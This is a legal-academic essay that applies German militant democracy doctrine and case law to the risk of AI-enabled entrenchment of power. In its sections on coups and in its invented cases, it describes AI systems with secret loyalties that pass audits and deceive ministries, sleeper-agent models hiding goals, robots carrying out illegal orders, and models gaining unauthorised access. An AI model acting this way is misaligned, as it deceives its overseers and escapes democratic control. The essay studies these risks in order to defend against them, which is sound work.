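# Militant democracy as a legal model against AI-enabled entrenchment

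## Militant democracy and the problem of AI-enabled entrenchment

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may legally restrict people who seek to abolish it, even before they succeed. The restrictions usually fall on political rights. For example, a court may dissolve a party, a parliament may bar a movement's members from office, or the police may forbid a march. Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, contains the most developed version. During the Cold War the usual targets were fascist and communist organisations. *Militant Democracy, Populism, Illiberalism* (Bourne and Rijpkema, 2022) describes how the idea later spread to terrorism and then, less comfortably, to populist parties that win elections and govern. Another possible target is a person or small group that uses advanced artificial intelligence to take or keep power beyond the reach of voters and courts.

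### Loewenstein and the fall of Weimar

Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist of Jewish descent who left for the United States after the Nazis took power in 1933, named and developed the theory of militant democracy. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he argued that fascism was a technique for gaining and holding power, with no real philosophy, and that it succeeded because it adapted so well to democratic institutions. Fascist parties claimed freedom of speech, press and assembly, won seats, and paralysed the parliaments they sat in. Meanwhile, they built uniformed militias under the pretext of protecting their meetings. They kept to the letter of the law until they had worn down resistance, and only then moved to a coup. Where a constitution promised equal treatment to every party, the authorities had no grounds for denying it to fascist ones.

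Weimar Germany was the cautionary example for militant democracy. After the foreign minister Walther Rathenau was murdered in 1922, parliament passed a law to protect the republic, but Bavaria defied it and unsympathetic judges weakened it. Radical deputies used their parliamentary immunity to attack the state. After the election of September 1930, any constitutional amendment against the extremists needed their votes, so it had no realistic chance of passing. A ban on political uniforms in 1932 lasted less than two months. Loewenstein concluded that the republic had surrendered well before Hitler was legally appointed chancellor.

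If democracy stands for free speech and fair play for all opinions, it seems to give up its own justification when it adopts a remedy that curtails them. Loewenstein answered with an analogy to war. Democracies had suspended constitutional guarantees during the First World War with little serious objection, and Loewenstein argued that fascism had now declared war from within. On this view, rights are the basis for compromise among people who disagree but are loyal to the system, and a movement that sets out to destroy the system is no longer part of that arrangement. Loewenstein was prepared to violate fundamental principles to save them. To the objection that no law can suppress an idea, as Bismarck's ban on the socialists had shown, Loewenstein replied that fascism was a technique rather than an idea, and could be beaten once people recognised it.

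In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), Loewenstein sorted Europe's new defensive laws into fourteen groups, from party bans and weapons controls to loyalty rules for officials and a special political police. Finland successfully applied its anti-communist laws to the semi-fascist Lapua movement and remained a democracy. Czechoslovakia had the most thorough laws, which let the government dissolve a subversive party, subject to a court's final decision. Even there, the banned German nationalists regrouped under a new name and in 1935 won one seat fewer than the largest governing party.

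Estonia is an awkward example for militant democracy because President Konstantin Päts used emergency powers to crush a fascist movement and then governed through a single official party. Loewenstein considered this a transitional stage and was willing to recommend "authoritarian" democracy as long as rulers stayed answerable to the people. But Päts never restored party competition before the Soviet occupation of 1940, so the emergency powers that kept the fascists out left voters with a ruler they could not remove.

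### The instruments of the Basic Law

The Basic Law adopts the idea that a constitution may defend itself, and it leaves the most serious decisions to judges. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party. Most of the instruments protect the "free democratic basic order", which the court defined in 2017 as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The table paraphrases the seven main provisions from the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (2022), in the English translation by Tomuschat, Currie, Kommers and Kerr.

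| Article | Instrument |
|---|---|
| 9(2) | Prohibits associations that break the criminal law or work against the constitutional order or international understanding |
| 18 | Forfeiture of basic rights: a person who abuses listed freedoms, such as speech, assembly or property, to fight the basic order loses them |
| 20(4) | Right to resist: all Germans may resist anyone seeking to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available |
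| 21(2) | Makes parties unconstitutional if they seek to undermine or abolish the basic order or endanger the state's existence |
| 21(3) | Excludes parties oriented towards those ends from state funding and tax benefits |
| 79(3) | Eternity clause: no amendment may touch human dignity, the principles of Article 20 or the basic federal structure |
| 91 | Lets a state call in outside police against an imminent danger to the basic order, and lets the federal government take command if that state will not or cannot act |

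Several of these measures presuppose an attacker who has not yet won power. Bourne and Rijpkema note that lawmakers conceived the party ban, at least implicitly, as a way to stop an extremist opposition from reaching government. Their prominent exception is Turkey's ban of the Refah party in 1998. Such measures are harder to use against an attacker who already commands the police or who never needed a party.

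### What entrenchment means

Entrenchment here means that rulers hold power in a way that elections, courts and other lawful means can no longer undo. Lawyers also call a constitutional clause entrenched when it is hard to amend. Article 79(3) is entrenched in that sense, but it fixes certain principles in place no matter who governs and does not keep any particular ruler in power.

Wealth and market dominance alone do not meet the test for entrenchment. A billionaire has more influence than other citizens, but a legislature can tax the fortune and a court can enforce the tax. A company that sells nine-tenths of a country's AI services can still be bound to obey a competition authority that orders its break-up. A party that wins five elections in a row has not entrenched itself if it could lose the sixth and would then leave office. Any of these advantages can become entrenchment, for instance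 when the competition authority can no longer run its own offices without the dominant company's software and the company is ready to exploit that. There may be no single moment when everyone notices the change.

A coup is therefore only one route to entrenchment. It is a way of seizing power, and entrenchment is a condition that may or may not follow. Entrenchment can also arise under a government that came to power lawfully. *AI-enabled* entrenchment depends on control of advanced AI, whether by officials, company executives or some other small group.

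### How AI could remove the need for supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen. It starts from the premise that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader could do without them if AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence, and could also run robots. The three authors argue that this raises the risk of a coup in three ways.

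One route to entrenchment is a workforce of AI systems loyal to the head of an institution. In one military scenario, a country under pressure from a rival replaces soldiers with AI-controlled robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which takes priority when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots carry out illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. Strikes and civil disobedience also lose much of their force, since the ruler can replace the strikers with AI systems.

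Loyalty can also be secret. A chief executive who has already replaced staff with obedient AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass this loyalty to the next, until some of the models ran military equipment. The third danger is exclusive access. If AI comes to automate AI research, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals, and a handful of people inside it might keep the strongest systems for themselves. They could use these systems to design weapons, hack the state's autonomous forces, or find weak points in a constitution. They might not need to control much of the army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

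How likely any of this is remains uncertain. Forethought wrote that all three dangers required AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025, and that the two kinds of loyalty also required governments or armies to deploy it. Part of that gap has since narrowed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists among the past year's documented concerns that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The evidence on secret loyalty is thinner. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. This work shows that concealment is possible, but it falls far short of showing that a system could pass an army's security tests and then carry out a coup.

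If the forecast is even roughly right, it undermines two of Loewenstein's assumptions. He worried little about armed revolt because he thought a determined government with a loyal army could always put one down, but now the army itself might be loyal to the wrong person. He also thought democracies had failed because they watched for secret plots while fascists, who needed crowds and publicity, worked in the open. A plot that relied on secretly loyal AI systems would not need crowds, so it could stay hidden. His claim that the threat is a technique carries over best. People who use AI to make themselves impossible to remove from power may have no political programme, and a law that targets only extremist beliefs would miss them.

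### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented. They serve as tests for each part of the doctrine, and each puts the power in different hands.

A president wins a fair election and, during a border crisis, replaces most of the army's ground troops and the guards around the capital with autonomous machines. The contract for the machines requires them to put the president's orders first. Three years later the president loses the next election, calls the count fraudulent and orders the machines to close the parliament building, which they do without hurting anyone. The supreme court rules against the president the same week, but nobody is left to enforce the ruling.

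**The company leader.** The founder of an AI company supplies models to ministries, banks, the electricity grid and the army. On the founder's instructions, a few engineers train the models to serve the founder's interests whenever these conflict with the customer's, and to hide that they are doing so. The models pass every audit. When the finance ministry drafts a bill to break up the company, the ministry's AI advisers steer officials towards a version that is harmless to the company, and a minister who persists has their private messages published in the newspapers. The founder holds no office, belongs to no party and has never spoken against democracy.

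Suppose a party wins two-thirds of the seats honestly. Its leaders then use AI to redraw every constituency, to write hundreds of small changes to the laws on courts, broadcasting and campaign finance, and to pick out opposition donors for tax inspections. Each measure passes by the proper procedure, and most would be defensible alone. Elections still take place on time. But after six years the opposition can win 55 per cent of the vote and remain a minority in parliament, and the judges who might object owe their posts to the party.

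### What AI statutes count as a catastrophe

Ordinary criminal law covers open rebellion, as Loewenstein observed of the 1930s. The new statutes on the most powerful AI models are a natural place to look for rules against quieter forms of entrenchment. The leading example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within fifteen days.

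Much therefore hangs on the meaning of catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two results: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

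- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

A violent coup could easily cross these thresholds, but the invented cases mostly do not. The president's machines injure nobody, and they obey their user, so they evade no one's control. (The exception for lawful federal activity should not cover an illegal order, though in the United States there would be disputes about which orders are legal.) The company leader's models come closer, since they deceive the ministries that use them. But the law still requires the deaths or the billion dollars in damage, and although it counts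 intangible property, control over a ministry's decisions is hardly property. The law's list of conduct includes nothing that the elected majority does with AI.

Other states have copied the definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York uses the same definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law, the third of its kind passed by a state, closely tracks those of California and New York. Illinois also requires independent audits. An auditor who worked from this definition would have much more reason to look into bioweapons and cyberattacks than to ask whom a model is loyal to.

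Drafting the law this way is defensible. Deaths and dollar losses can be counted, and a company can estimate them before it releases a model. Under a ban on "undemocratic" uses of AI, any government would be tempted to apply the word to its opponents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Bateman and colleagues acknowledge that SB 53 was designed as a first step.

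California's next steps on AI have so far addressed other issues. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights two laws passed that year that create a framework for independent AI audits. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, but the review covers only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "catastrophic risk". The legislature could still amend that definition directly, but to cover entrenchment it would have to describe a harm other than death, injury or property damage. Such a harm destroys what German constitutional law has, since 1949, called the free democratic basic order.

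## What the law protects: the free democratic basic order

The Basic Law uses the phrase "free democratic basic order" but does not define it. The Federal Constitutional Court first did so in 1952, when it banned the Socialist Reich Party, a party of committed National Socialists. It adopted a much shorter definition in 2017, when it declined to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD) because the party had no prospect of success. The 1952 definition is largely a list of institutions and safeguards, such as independent courts and competing parties. Someone who used AI to hold on to power could leave many of these in place. The 2017 definition is based on the purpose of the institutions, so keeping them in name only is less likely to satisfy it.

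### From eight principles to three

In 1952 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court defined the free democratic basic order as one that excludes violent and arbitrary rule, where law governs and the people determine their own affairs through the will of the current majority. The court contrasted this order with the total state, which claims all power for itself and rejects human dignity, freedom and equality. The eight principles it derived from this definition closely resemble a list that parliament had written into the criminal code a year earlier.

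When the court banned the Communist Party in 1956, it added freedom of association and parliamentary government to the list, and referred to free elections at fairly short intervals. Later decisions added free speech, press and broadcasting freedom, religious freedom and the state's neutrality between faiths. Kluth (2017) warns in *Die erzwungene Verfassungsänderung* that a party that questioned any one of these guarantees could look, at first sight, like an enemy of the constitution. Other critics had complained since the 1960s that the list was vague, arbitrary and easy to abuse.

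The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) reduced the free democratic basic order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The judges reasoned that a party ban is an exception to the freedom of political debate, and that people must be able to criticise individual parts of the constitution without risking one. Only an attack on something a free democracy cannot do without should therefore be grounds for a ban. Kluth calls this reduction almost radical. *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* (2018) argues that the new definition brings German law closer to the case law of the European Court of Human Rights.

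The court replied that critics of the old list had confused the core of the basic order with conclusions drawn from that core in particular cases, and it did not admit that the list had been wrong. The full German text of the judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Kein Verbot der NPD* (2017), shows how this affected the eight principles.

| Principle in 1952 | Place in the 2017 definition |
|---|---|
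| Respect for the human rights in the Basic Law, above all life and free development | Dignity, in a narrower form |
| Sovereignty of the people | Democracy |
| Separation of powers | No separate mention; court oversight covers part of it |
| Responsibility of the government | A means of keeping state authority tied to the people |
| Legality of the administration | Rule of law; also a means of keeping officials tied to the people |
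| Independence of the courts | Rule of law |
| Several competing parties | A means of keeping politics open |
| Equal chances for all parties, with a right to opposition | A means of keeping politics open |

The court ranked opposition rights as only a means because a democracy can meet the same requirements in different ways. A party that wants to replace parliament with referendums does not attack the basic order for that reason alone, but a party that ridicules parliament in order to set up a one-party state does. The same reasoning also works against a government that keeps democratic institutions in name only, since having an opposition on paper is little evidence of democracy if citizens can't take part in politics as equals.

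### Dignity, democracy and the rule of law

Human dignity comes first, and it covers each person's individuality, identity and integrity, along with basic equality before the law. The Federal Constitutional Court assumes that people can make free decisions and shape their own lives, so the state may not reduce anyone to a "mere object" of its action. The judges conceded that this "object formula" has limits as a test, but thought it good enough for cases in which someone fundamentally denies that people have a claim to respect, especially by giving a collective absolute priority over the individual. Legally inferior status and degrading unequal treatment also violate dignity. The NPD's aims were incompatible with these principles. The court's press release on the case, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), describes a party that wanted to deprive foreigners,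 migrants and religious minorities of most of their rights.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht defines democracy as requiring that all citizens can take part equally in forming the political will and that those who exercise state authority answer to the people. Political will must pass from the people to the organs of the state, and nobody may arbitrarily exclude individuals from this process, even temporarily. The court also requires every act of state authority to derive from the will of the people through an unbroken "chain of legitimation" that runs from voters to the officials who carry out the state's tasks. This chain must give the people effective influence over what those officials do. The Nazi "Führer" principle violates these requirements because it replaces the people's will with a leader's.

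Under the rule of law, the law binds public authority and independent courts check that it does. The court also included the state's monopoly on force. Only state organs may use physical force, and they must be subject to the law and to judicial oversight. This second requirement matters a good deal for automated weapons, because a state that owns all the weapons but lets someone use them outside the law does not meet it.

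Recent disputes have mostly concerned dignity and democracy. In 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, from state funding for six years. Its decision, *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), applied a provision that protects the same basic order as the provision on party bans. JURIST's *German Constitutional Court bans state funding for far-right party* (2024) quotes the judges' finding that the party's programme violated both dignity and democracy. In August 2026 more than a thousand lawyers made the same two accusations against the Alternative for Germany, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). These cases concern parties that want to exclude people because of their origin, so they offer less guidance on who controls an army or whether a court can check a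 machine.

### Why the eternity clause protects more

The eternity clause, Article 79(3), also protects the republic and the federal structure, which the basic order leaves out. An early draft of the clause, from a constitutional convention at Herrenchiemsee, would have forbidden only amendments that abolished the basic order, but the final text went further. In 2017 the court therefore refused to use the clause to define what a party may not attack. Constitutional monarchies and centralised states can also be free democracies, so a party may campaign for a king or for the abolition of Germany's sixteen states without risking a ban on that ground, though it could not achieve either by amending the Basic Law. *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* notes that the legal commentator Jörn Ipsen had called the basic order and the standard in the eternity clause identical.

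The Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Self-protection mechanisms of the Basic Law* explains that the eternity clause prevents state organs from changing certain principles, while militant democracy restricts how people form a political will in society. Limiting what parliament can enact restricts citizens' freedom much less than limiting what they can advocate. The list of principles a party is forbidden to attack should therefore be shorter than the list of principles protected from amendment.

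The shorter list also suits AI-enabled entrenchment better. Suppose a federal government ran the administration of all sixteen states through one AI system controlled from Berlin. This would strip German federalism of its substance, but nobody would have entrenched themselves if voters could still replace the government and courts could still correct the system. A French or British reader might find the arrangement normal. The power to correct a government depends much more on elections and courts than on how territory is divided.

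An attack on any one of the three elements is enough, because the court considers them interlocked. People with an inferior legal status cannot vote as equals, and an election has little effect if the loser's soldiers ignore the result. A party therefore can't defend itself by professing loyalty to the other two elements. An attack also doesn't require a finished plan for a new system. "Abolishing" the basic order means doing away with at least one element or putting another order in its place, but a party can "undermine" it just by noticeably threatening one element, even if nobody yet knows what the party wants instead.

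The court's definition is useful against people who want power and have no particular ideology. The president in the first test case might sincerely admire the constitution, including its rights, and object only to leaving office. Under the definition, that objection alone would threaten the basic order.

### How four uses of AI fare

**Automated forces that answer to one person** are the clearest breach. The president's contract requires the machines to put presidential orders first, so the law does not bind them in the way the court demands. The state still owns the machines, but ownership is only half of the monopoly on force. On a strict reading, the breach begins when the army deploys the machines, three years before they close the parliament building. After the lost election, the arrangement also breaches the principle of democracy, because no chain of legitimation connects the voters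 to the person giving the orders.

Every army depends on obedience to a commander, but that obedience is supposed to end where the law does, and the contract removes that limit. The court has long been suspicious of organisations without one. Its press statement on the Socialist Reich Party (Federal Constitutional Court, 1952) stressed that the party saw itself as an order based on absolute obedience. Forethought's robots are a harder case because they follow both the law and the head of state, with no order of priority. They might behave lawfully for years. If the government knew about the conflict and refused to resolve it, a court could reasonably see a noticeable threat to the rule of law. If nobody had spotted the conflict, it would be a dangerous defect, but hard to call an attack on the constitution.

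Total surveillance, where a government uses AI to read every message and follow every journey, is harder to classify as a breach of dignity. The court's admission about the object formula weakens the objection that such surveillance treats people as objects, and the equality part of dignity doesn't help much if the state watches everybody alike. The breach becomes clear once the government uses the data to sort people into legal classes, for example by denying jobs or travel to those whom the software rates as disloyal.

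Surveillance can also damage democracy through fear. In the NPD case, the court held that a party may meet part of the test for a ban by creating an "atmosphere of fear" that is likely to undermine free and equal participation in the long term. This can happen even in a limited area, but the court required objective signs, not just feelings of threat. The court was considering intimidation by a party, but its reasoning also applies to a town where people stop going to opposition meetings because cameras identify everyone who attends. Falling attendance or a drop in the number of candidates would be objective evidence.

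Surveillance alone cannot show that the basic order is under attack, because militant democracy itself relies on surveillance. The court regards secret observation of hostile parties as generally lawful if it is authorized by statute, protects the basic order and is proportionate. An AI system could make it practical to observe every party, including loyal ones. Proportionality would then be the main limit, and a government that had already captured the courts could easily satisfy it.

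**Mass persuasion** fits the definition worst. In *The Constitutional Dimension of AI*, Simoncini (2026) argues that the core of political power is shifting from a monopoly of force to a monopoly of persuasion. People increasingly get their information from platforms and chatbots, and whoever controls these can guide their decisions without threatening them. Political will is supposed to travel from the people to the government, but a government with this control could reverse that while still holding honest elections, by shaping what people want before they vote.

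The democracy element is hard to apply to AI persuasion because democratic politics consists largely of persuasion. The court calls the open contest of ideas the most effective weapon against totalitarian ideologies. A governing party that uses excellent AI to argue for its programme has done nothing wrong, even if the argument works unusually well. The element is clearly violated only when persuasion shuts other people out. If most citizens consult two or three assistants, and the government orders the companies behind them to leave out the opposition's views, it has arbitrarily excluded people from the political process.

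Covert campaigns lie somewhere between these cases. A ministry that runs a million fake citizen accounts online silences nobody, but it weakens equal participation because one participant has a million voices. The better view is that this breaches the democracy element when a state body does it, because the state is then manufacturing the popular will it is supposed to receive. But the court has not said how much of this is too much, so a judge would have to decide. The effect on voters would also be hard to prove. Simoncini diagnoses a shift in the nature of power, but even on his account the new power so far exists alongside the older forms.

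**Administration that no court can review** breaches the rule of law almost by definition. The practical question is when review has disappeared. Simoncini gives everyday examples of people handing decisions to machines. Judges receive a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. A bank director who wants to depart from an algorithm's credit profile must ask a superior for permission. Italy's education authorities used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, in a case that reached the Council of State. Courts can still review the decisions in all these examples, though the bank's rule shows how an organisation can make it inconvenient to disagree with the software.

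A statute that barred courts from examining automated decisions would be a clear breach. An opaque system is a more complicated case. If a tax office sends a judge a full technical record that no human expert can interpret, the judge can still protect the taxpayer by annulling any decision the office cannot explain, so judicial review survives. Review is lost once the judge must accept the result because the system is usually right, or can check it only by using another copy of the same system. Democracy is also at stake if a minister cannot change what the software does, because neither voters nor officials can then control its decisions.

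The **elected majority** in the third test case does none of these things in an extreme form, and each of its many small measures is lawful. Together, however, they damage equal participation, because 55 per cent of the vote no longer wins a majority, and they weaken the independence of the courts. The Federal Constitutional Court described something similar in 1952, with Hitler as its example. It said that modern revolutions proceed through many hostile acts that look minor on their own and reveal their aim only as a whole.

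Still, the case would be much harder to prove than the president's. Many respectable electoral systems sometimes give more seats to a party with fewer votes, and politicians appoint judges in many democracies. The party's lawyers could defend each law by pointing to a country that has a similar one. They could add that the party has only adjusted the means, since the 2017 definition no longer names the separation of powers or treats equal chances for parties as a core principle. The case against the party has to rest on the laws in combination, because no free democracy has all of them at once, tuned by the same software to keep the same people in office.

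### When the power is private

The largest gap in the court's definition concerns the company leader, because the definition is about the state. Dignity bars reducing people to objects of state action, democracy demands accountability for state authority, and the rule of law binds public authority. In the second test case, the ministers hold office lawfully, the courts are open and parliament meets as usual, so every element can remain formally intact even though the founder decides which bills survive.

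Party bans protect the state's order from political parties, which are private associations, so being a private person doesn't by itself distinguish the founder from the targets of a ban. But the parties the court has dealt with wanted to replace that order, and the founder does not, since a functioning and respected government is worth more to the company than a broken one.

A closer reading closes part of the gap. The people must have an effective influence on what officials do, and they don't have it if hidden instructions in the ministry's AI advisers determine what officials recommend. During ban proceedings, the court requires the state to withdraw its police informants from a party's leadership, because they have conflicting loyalties and their presence inevitably affects the party's decisions. The judges did not require proof of what any one informant had changed, because this would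 usually be impossible to trace. An AI adviser that secretly serves its maker has the same conflict of loyalties, and its influence would be just as hard to trace. The informant rule protects parties from the state, so it does not apply directly, but its reasoning supports treating secret loyalty inside a ministry as a breach of democracy. The case is no longer difficult if the army's models also put the founder ahead of their commanders, because the state has then lost its monopoly on force.

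Open pressure is a different case. Suppose the models contain no hidden loyalty, but the founder announces that the company will stop serving the banks and the electricity grid if parliament passes the break-up bill. Nobody has deceived an official or used a weapon. Members of parliament can still vote as they please, but if they pass the bill, they will have to explain the power cuts to their constituents.

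Simoncini argues that such control is already public power. On this account, constitutional law has always followed power, restraining monarchs in the nineteenth century and parliaments and states after the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth. The power that now needs restraint is technological, and it matters little whether its holder is public or private. Simoncini cites Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, who said that true sovereignty lies in the ability to control outcomes rather than in the power to make laws. A company that can switch off a country's payments has that ability, so it should have to answer to the people and obey independent courts, as a ministry does.

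A strong reply is that a company has no right to command anyone, and its power rests on contracts and property, which a legislature can change. If it did exercise state authority, the court's own test would require a chain of legitimation from the voters to its managers, which would amount to nationalisation. Companies and their owners also have rights against the state, which they would lose if the law treated them as part of it. The court shortened its definition so that fewer people would count as enemies of the constitution. Adding every indispensable supplier would widen the definition again, and governments would be tempted to use it against any media or technology company they disliked.

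Simoncini points out that European constitutional law already applies some constitutional rights against private parties without turning them into state bodies. Simoncini's own proposal, "hybrid constitutionalism", would build legal protections into technology at the design stage, and it too would not require treating a large AI company as a government.

The reply is right about most companies, including very powerful ones, but it assumes that the legislature can still use its powers. This can be checked by estimating how long the government would need to move its payment systems to another supplier. If it could switch within a month, it is bargaining with the founder, though it may well get a poor deal. If it would need three years, with no working banks in the meantime, it cannot carry out its own law. The people's influence on the state is then no longer effective in the court's sense,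 even though the founder has never held office and every ministry is still running.

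## How serious the threat must be: aims, action and possible success

Under Article 21(2), the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party for "seeking" to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order, but not merely for being hostile to it. Since 2017 the court has taken "seeking" to mean planned action with some possibility of success. The NPD met every part of this test except the possibility of success. A person working towards AI-enabled entrenchment would probably have ample means of succeeding but no declared aim that a court could hold against them.

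### Aims, conduct and preparation

The Federal Constitutional Court first looks for a party's real aims, whatever the party professes, and counts short-term and secondary aims as well as final ones. The programme is usually the main source. Judges also read leaders' speeches, party newspapers, training materials and the works of authors whom the party treats as authorities, so a party gains little by leaving its real aims out of its programme. The NPD's programme was openly discriminatory, and its chairman confirmed at the hearing that the programme matched the party's convictions.

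The conduct of supporters can also reveal a party's aims, but the court first has to decide whose conduct counts. The leaders' conduct nearly always does. An ordinary member's act counts if it was political and the party approved or tolerated it, for example by failing to discipline the member when it could have. The conduct of supporters outside the party normally counts only if the party influenced or endorsed it. A crime counts only if it has a specific link to the party, such as material help or the involvement of party members.

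These rules mattered in the NPD case. The Bundesrat, the parliamentary chamber representing Germany's states, had applied for the ban. It cited 1,031 offences against asylum seekers' homes in 2015, 177 of them violent, and argued that the party had helped create the climate for them. The judges called the party's agitation inhuman but refused to attribute the attacks to the party on that basis.

The party must then actively fight the basic order, not merely profess its aims. The court requires systematic action, meaning continual work towards an unconstitutional goal, so a few outbursts by individual members are not enough. This work must also amount to "qualified preparation", meaning that it is purposefully connected to ending the basic order, but it need not be illegal. The NPD trained activists, ran for office, held rallies and courted other far-right groups under what it called a four-pillar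 strategy, and the court accepted this as systematic.

If a party meets all the conditions for a ban under Article 21(2), the judges must ban it. They cannot choose a milder sanction, and they do not ask separately whether a ban would be proportionate, so any restraint has to come from the conditions themselves.

### Possible success

In its 1956 judgment against the Communist Party, the court held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. Molier and Rijpkema (2018), in *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, describe how the party's electoral strength plummeted while the case was pending, which cast doubt on the need for a ban. The Federal Constitutional Court (1956) noted that by the end of the five-year proceedings the Communists sat only in the state parliaments of Bremen and Lower Saxony. The judges still dissolved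 the party and confiscated its assets. They considered the political expediency of a ban a matter for the government, which had chosen to bring the case.

The court expressly abandoned this position in 2017. It now requires potentiality, meaning specific and weighty indications that the party's attack on the basic order could succeed. Success does not have to be probable, and no concrete danger has to exist yet. But the party must have enough influence to make success conceivable, and it must be using that influence. The judges weigh factors such as the party's membership, money, organisation, votes, allies, public offices and methods. Violence is itself a weighty indication of possible success, as is the "atmosphere of fear" the court described in the same judgment.

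The NPD's figures were poor on every count.

| Indicator | Position of the NPD |
|---|---|
| Members | 5,048 at the end of 2013, down from 28,000 in 1969 |
| Federal election, 2013 | 1.3 per cent, no seats |
| European election, 2014 | 1.0 per cent, one seat |
| State parliaments | No seats after the 2016 election in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania |
| Local councils | 367 seats, out of more than 200,000 nationwide |

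The court also looked for local strongholds. The party had won as much as 27.2 per cent in some places, but most were so small that this did not win it a seat. In Anklam, a town the Bundesrat had portrayed as a zone of NPD dominance, the party held two of 25 council seats. Far-right residents controlled the tiny village of Jamel, which the judges treated as a unique case. No other party would work with the NPD, and people stayed away from events once they realised the party was behind them. Attendance at one series of anti-Islam marches fell from about 600 to 120 for this reason. The court counted some 20 acts of violence over more than ten years, most of them scuffles around demonstrations, and found no general tendency to use force.

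Hogan (2022), in *Analyzing The Risk Thresholds For Banning Political Parties After NPD II*, defends the change on the grounds that banning a group that threatens nobody is arbitrary and that a party that stays in electoral politics may become more moderate. But the change requires judges to predict the future, and Hogan warns that a majority could exploit such a speculative test against its opponents. He thinks Germany can accept this risk because its provision is narrow and its judges are unusually well protected from political pressure. He recommends a stricter test for countries with broader rules or weaker courts.

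Critics also find potentiality unclear. Molier and Rijpkema cite the German legal scholar Kingreen, who argues that specific indications of success are in effect a concrete danger. He asks which danger the court means if it does not require a concrete one. Molier and Rijpkema add that nobody knows how many seats would be enough, or how to treat a large party with which all the others refuse to govern. The court listed the relevant facts without explaining how to weigh them.

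### Losing state money without a chance of success

The 2017 judgment left Germany with a party that opposed the constitution, could not be banned and received public money. The judges had hinted at a remedy, and parliament amended Article 21 that summer. The new third paragraph excludes a party from state funding if it is merely "oriented towards" undermining or abolishing the basic order. The change from "seek" was deliberate, since a party can be oriented towards a goal that it has no hope of reaching.

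In its January 2024 ruling against Die Heimat, as the NPD was by then called, the Federal Constitutional Court still required planned action against the basic order but held that potentiality was irrelevant. The party had 3,199 members at the end of 2020 and won 0.1 per cent of the vote in the 2021 federal election, so it was even weaker than when its weakness had saved it from a ban. Its six-year exclusion from state funding had little immediate effect. According to DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party* (2024), the party was already too unpopular to qualify for subsidies, although it still received tax relief.

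Losing state funding could be severe for a stronger party. The NPD received €1.3 million from the state in 2015, and Molier and Rijpkema report that Kingreen and another scholar, Ipsen, think cutting off such money could work as a ban in practice. If so, the legislature would have lowered the threshold that the court had just raised. But a party without subsidies can still campaign and sit in parliament, and Ipsen accepts that the measure cannot fully replace a ban.

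This lower tier is a better model for AI law than the ban, because it lets a state stop supporting a hostile organisation without meeting the test for destroying it. Governments support AI companies by buying from them. A finance ministry that discovered its AI advisers were secretly loyal to the founder of the company that supplied them would have good reason to cancel the contract at once, without first working out whether the founder could take control of the country. Breaking up the company or seizing its computers would require evidence that the founder could succeed. But Kingreen and Ipsen's objection applies here too, since a company that depends on government contracts might not survive losing them.

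### Refah and the question of imminence

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can review a party ban as a restriction on freedom of association. Its leading case is *Refah Partisi v Turkey* (2003), about an Islamist party that had governed in coalition for a year before Turkey's constitutional court dissolved it. The Strasbourg court asked whether there was plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was "sufficiently imminent", whether the party could be held responsible for what its leaders and members had said and done, and whether this conduct gave a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy.

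Refah was much stronger than the NPD. It had won about 22 per cent of the vote in 1995 and held 158 of 450 seats in parliament. A poll in January 1997 put its support at 38 per cent and forecast 67 per cent at an election four years later. The court admitted that such polls are uncertain but concluded that Refah had a real chance of governing alone, without the compromises of a coalition. It upheld the ban and ruled that a state does not have to wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its plans.

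The German judges maintain that potentiality meets this standard. They point out that the Strasbourg court approved Spain's bans on Basque parties linked to terrorism without considering how small the parties were. They also argue that Germany's experience with the Nazis justifies acting earlier than other countries might. Hogan still considers potentiality the lower threshold, and Molier and Rijpkema think the Strasbourg court would probably have found a ban on the NPD premature.

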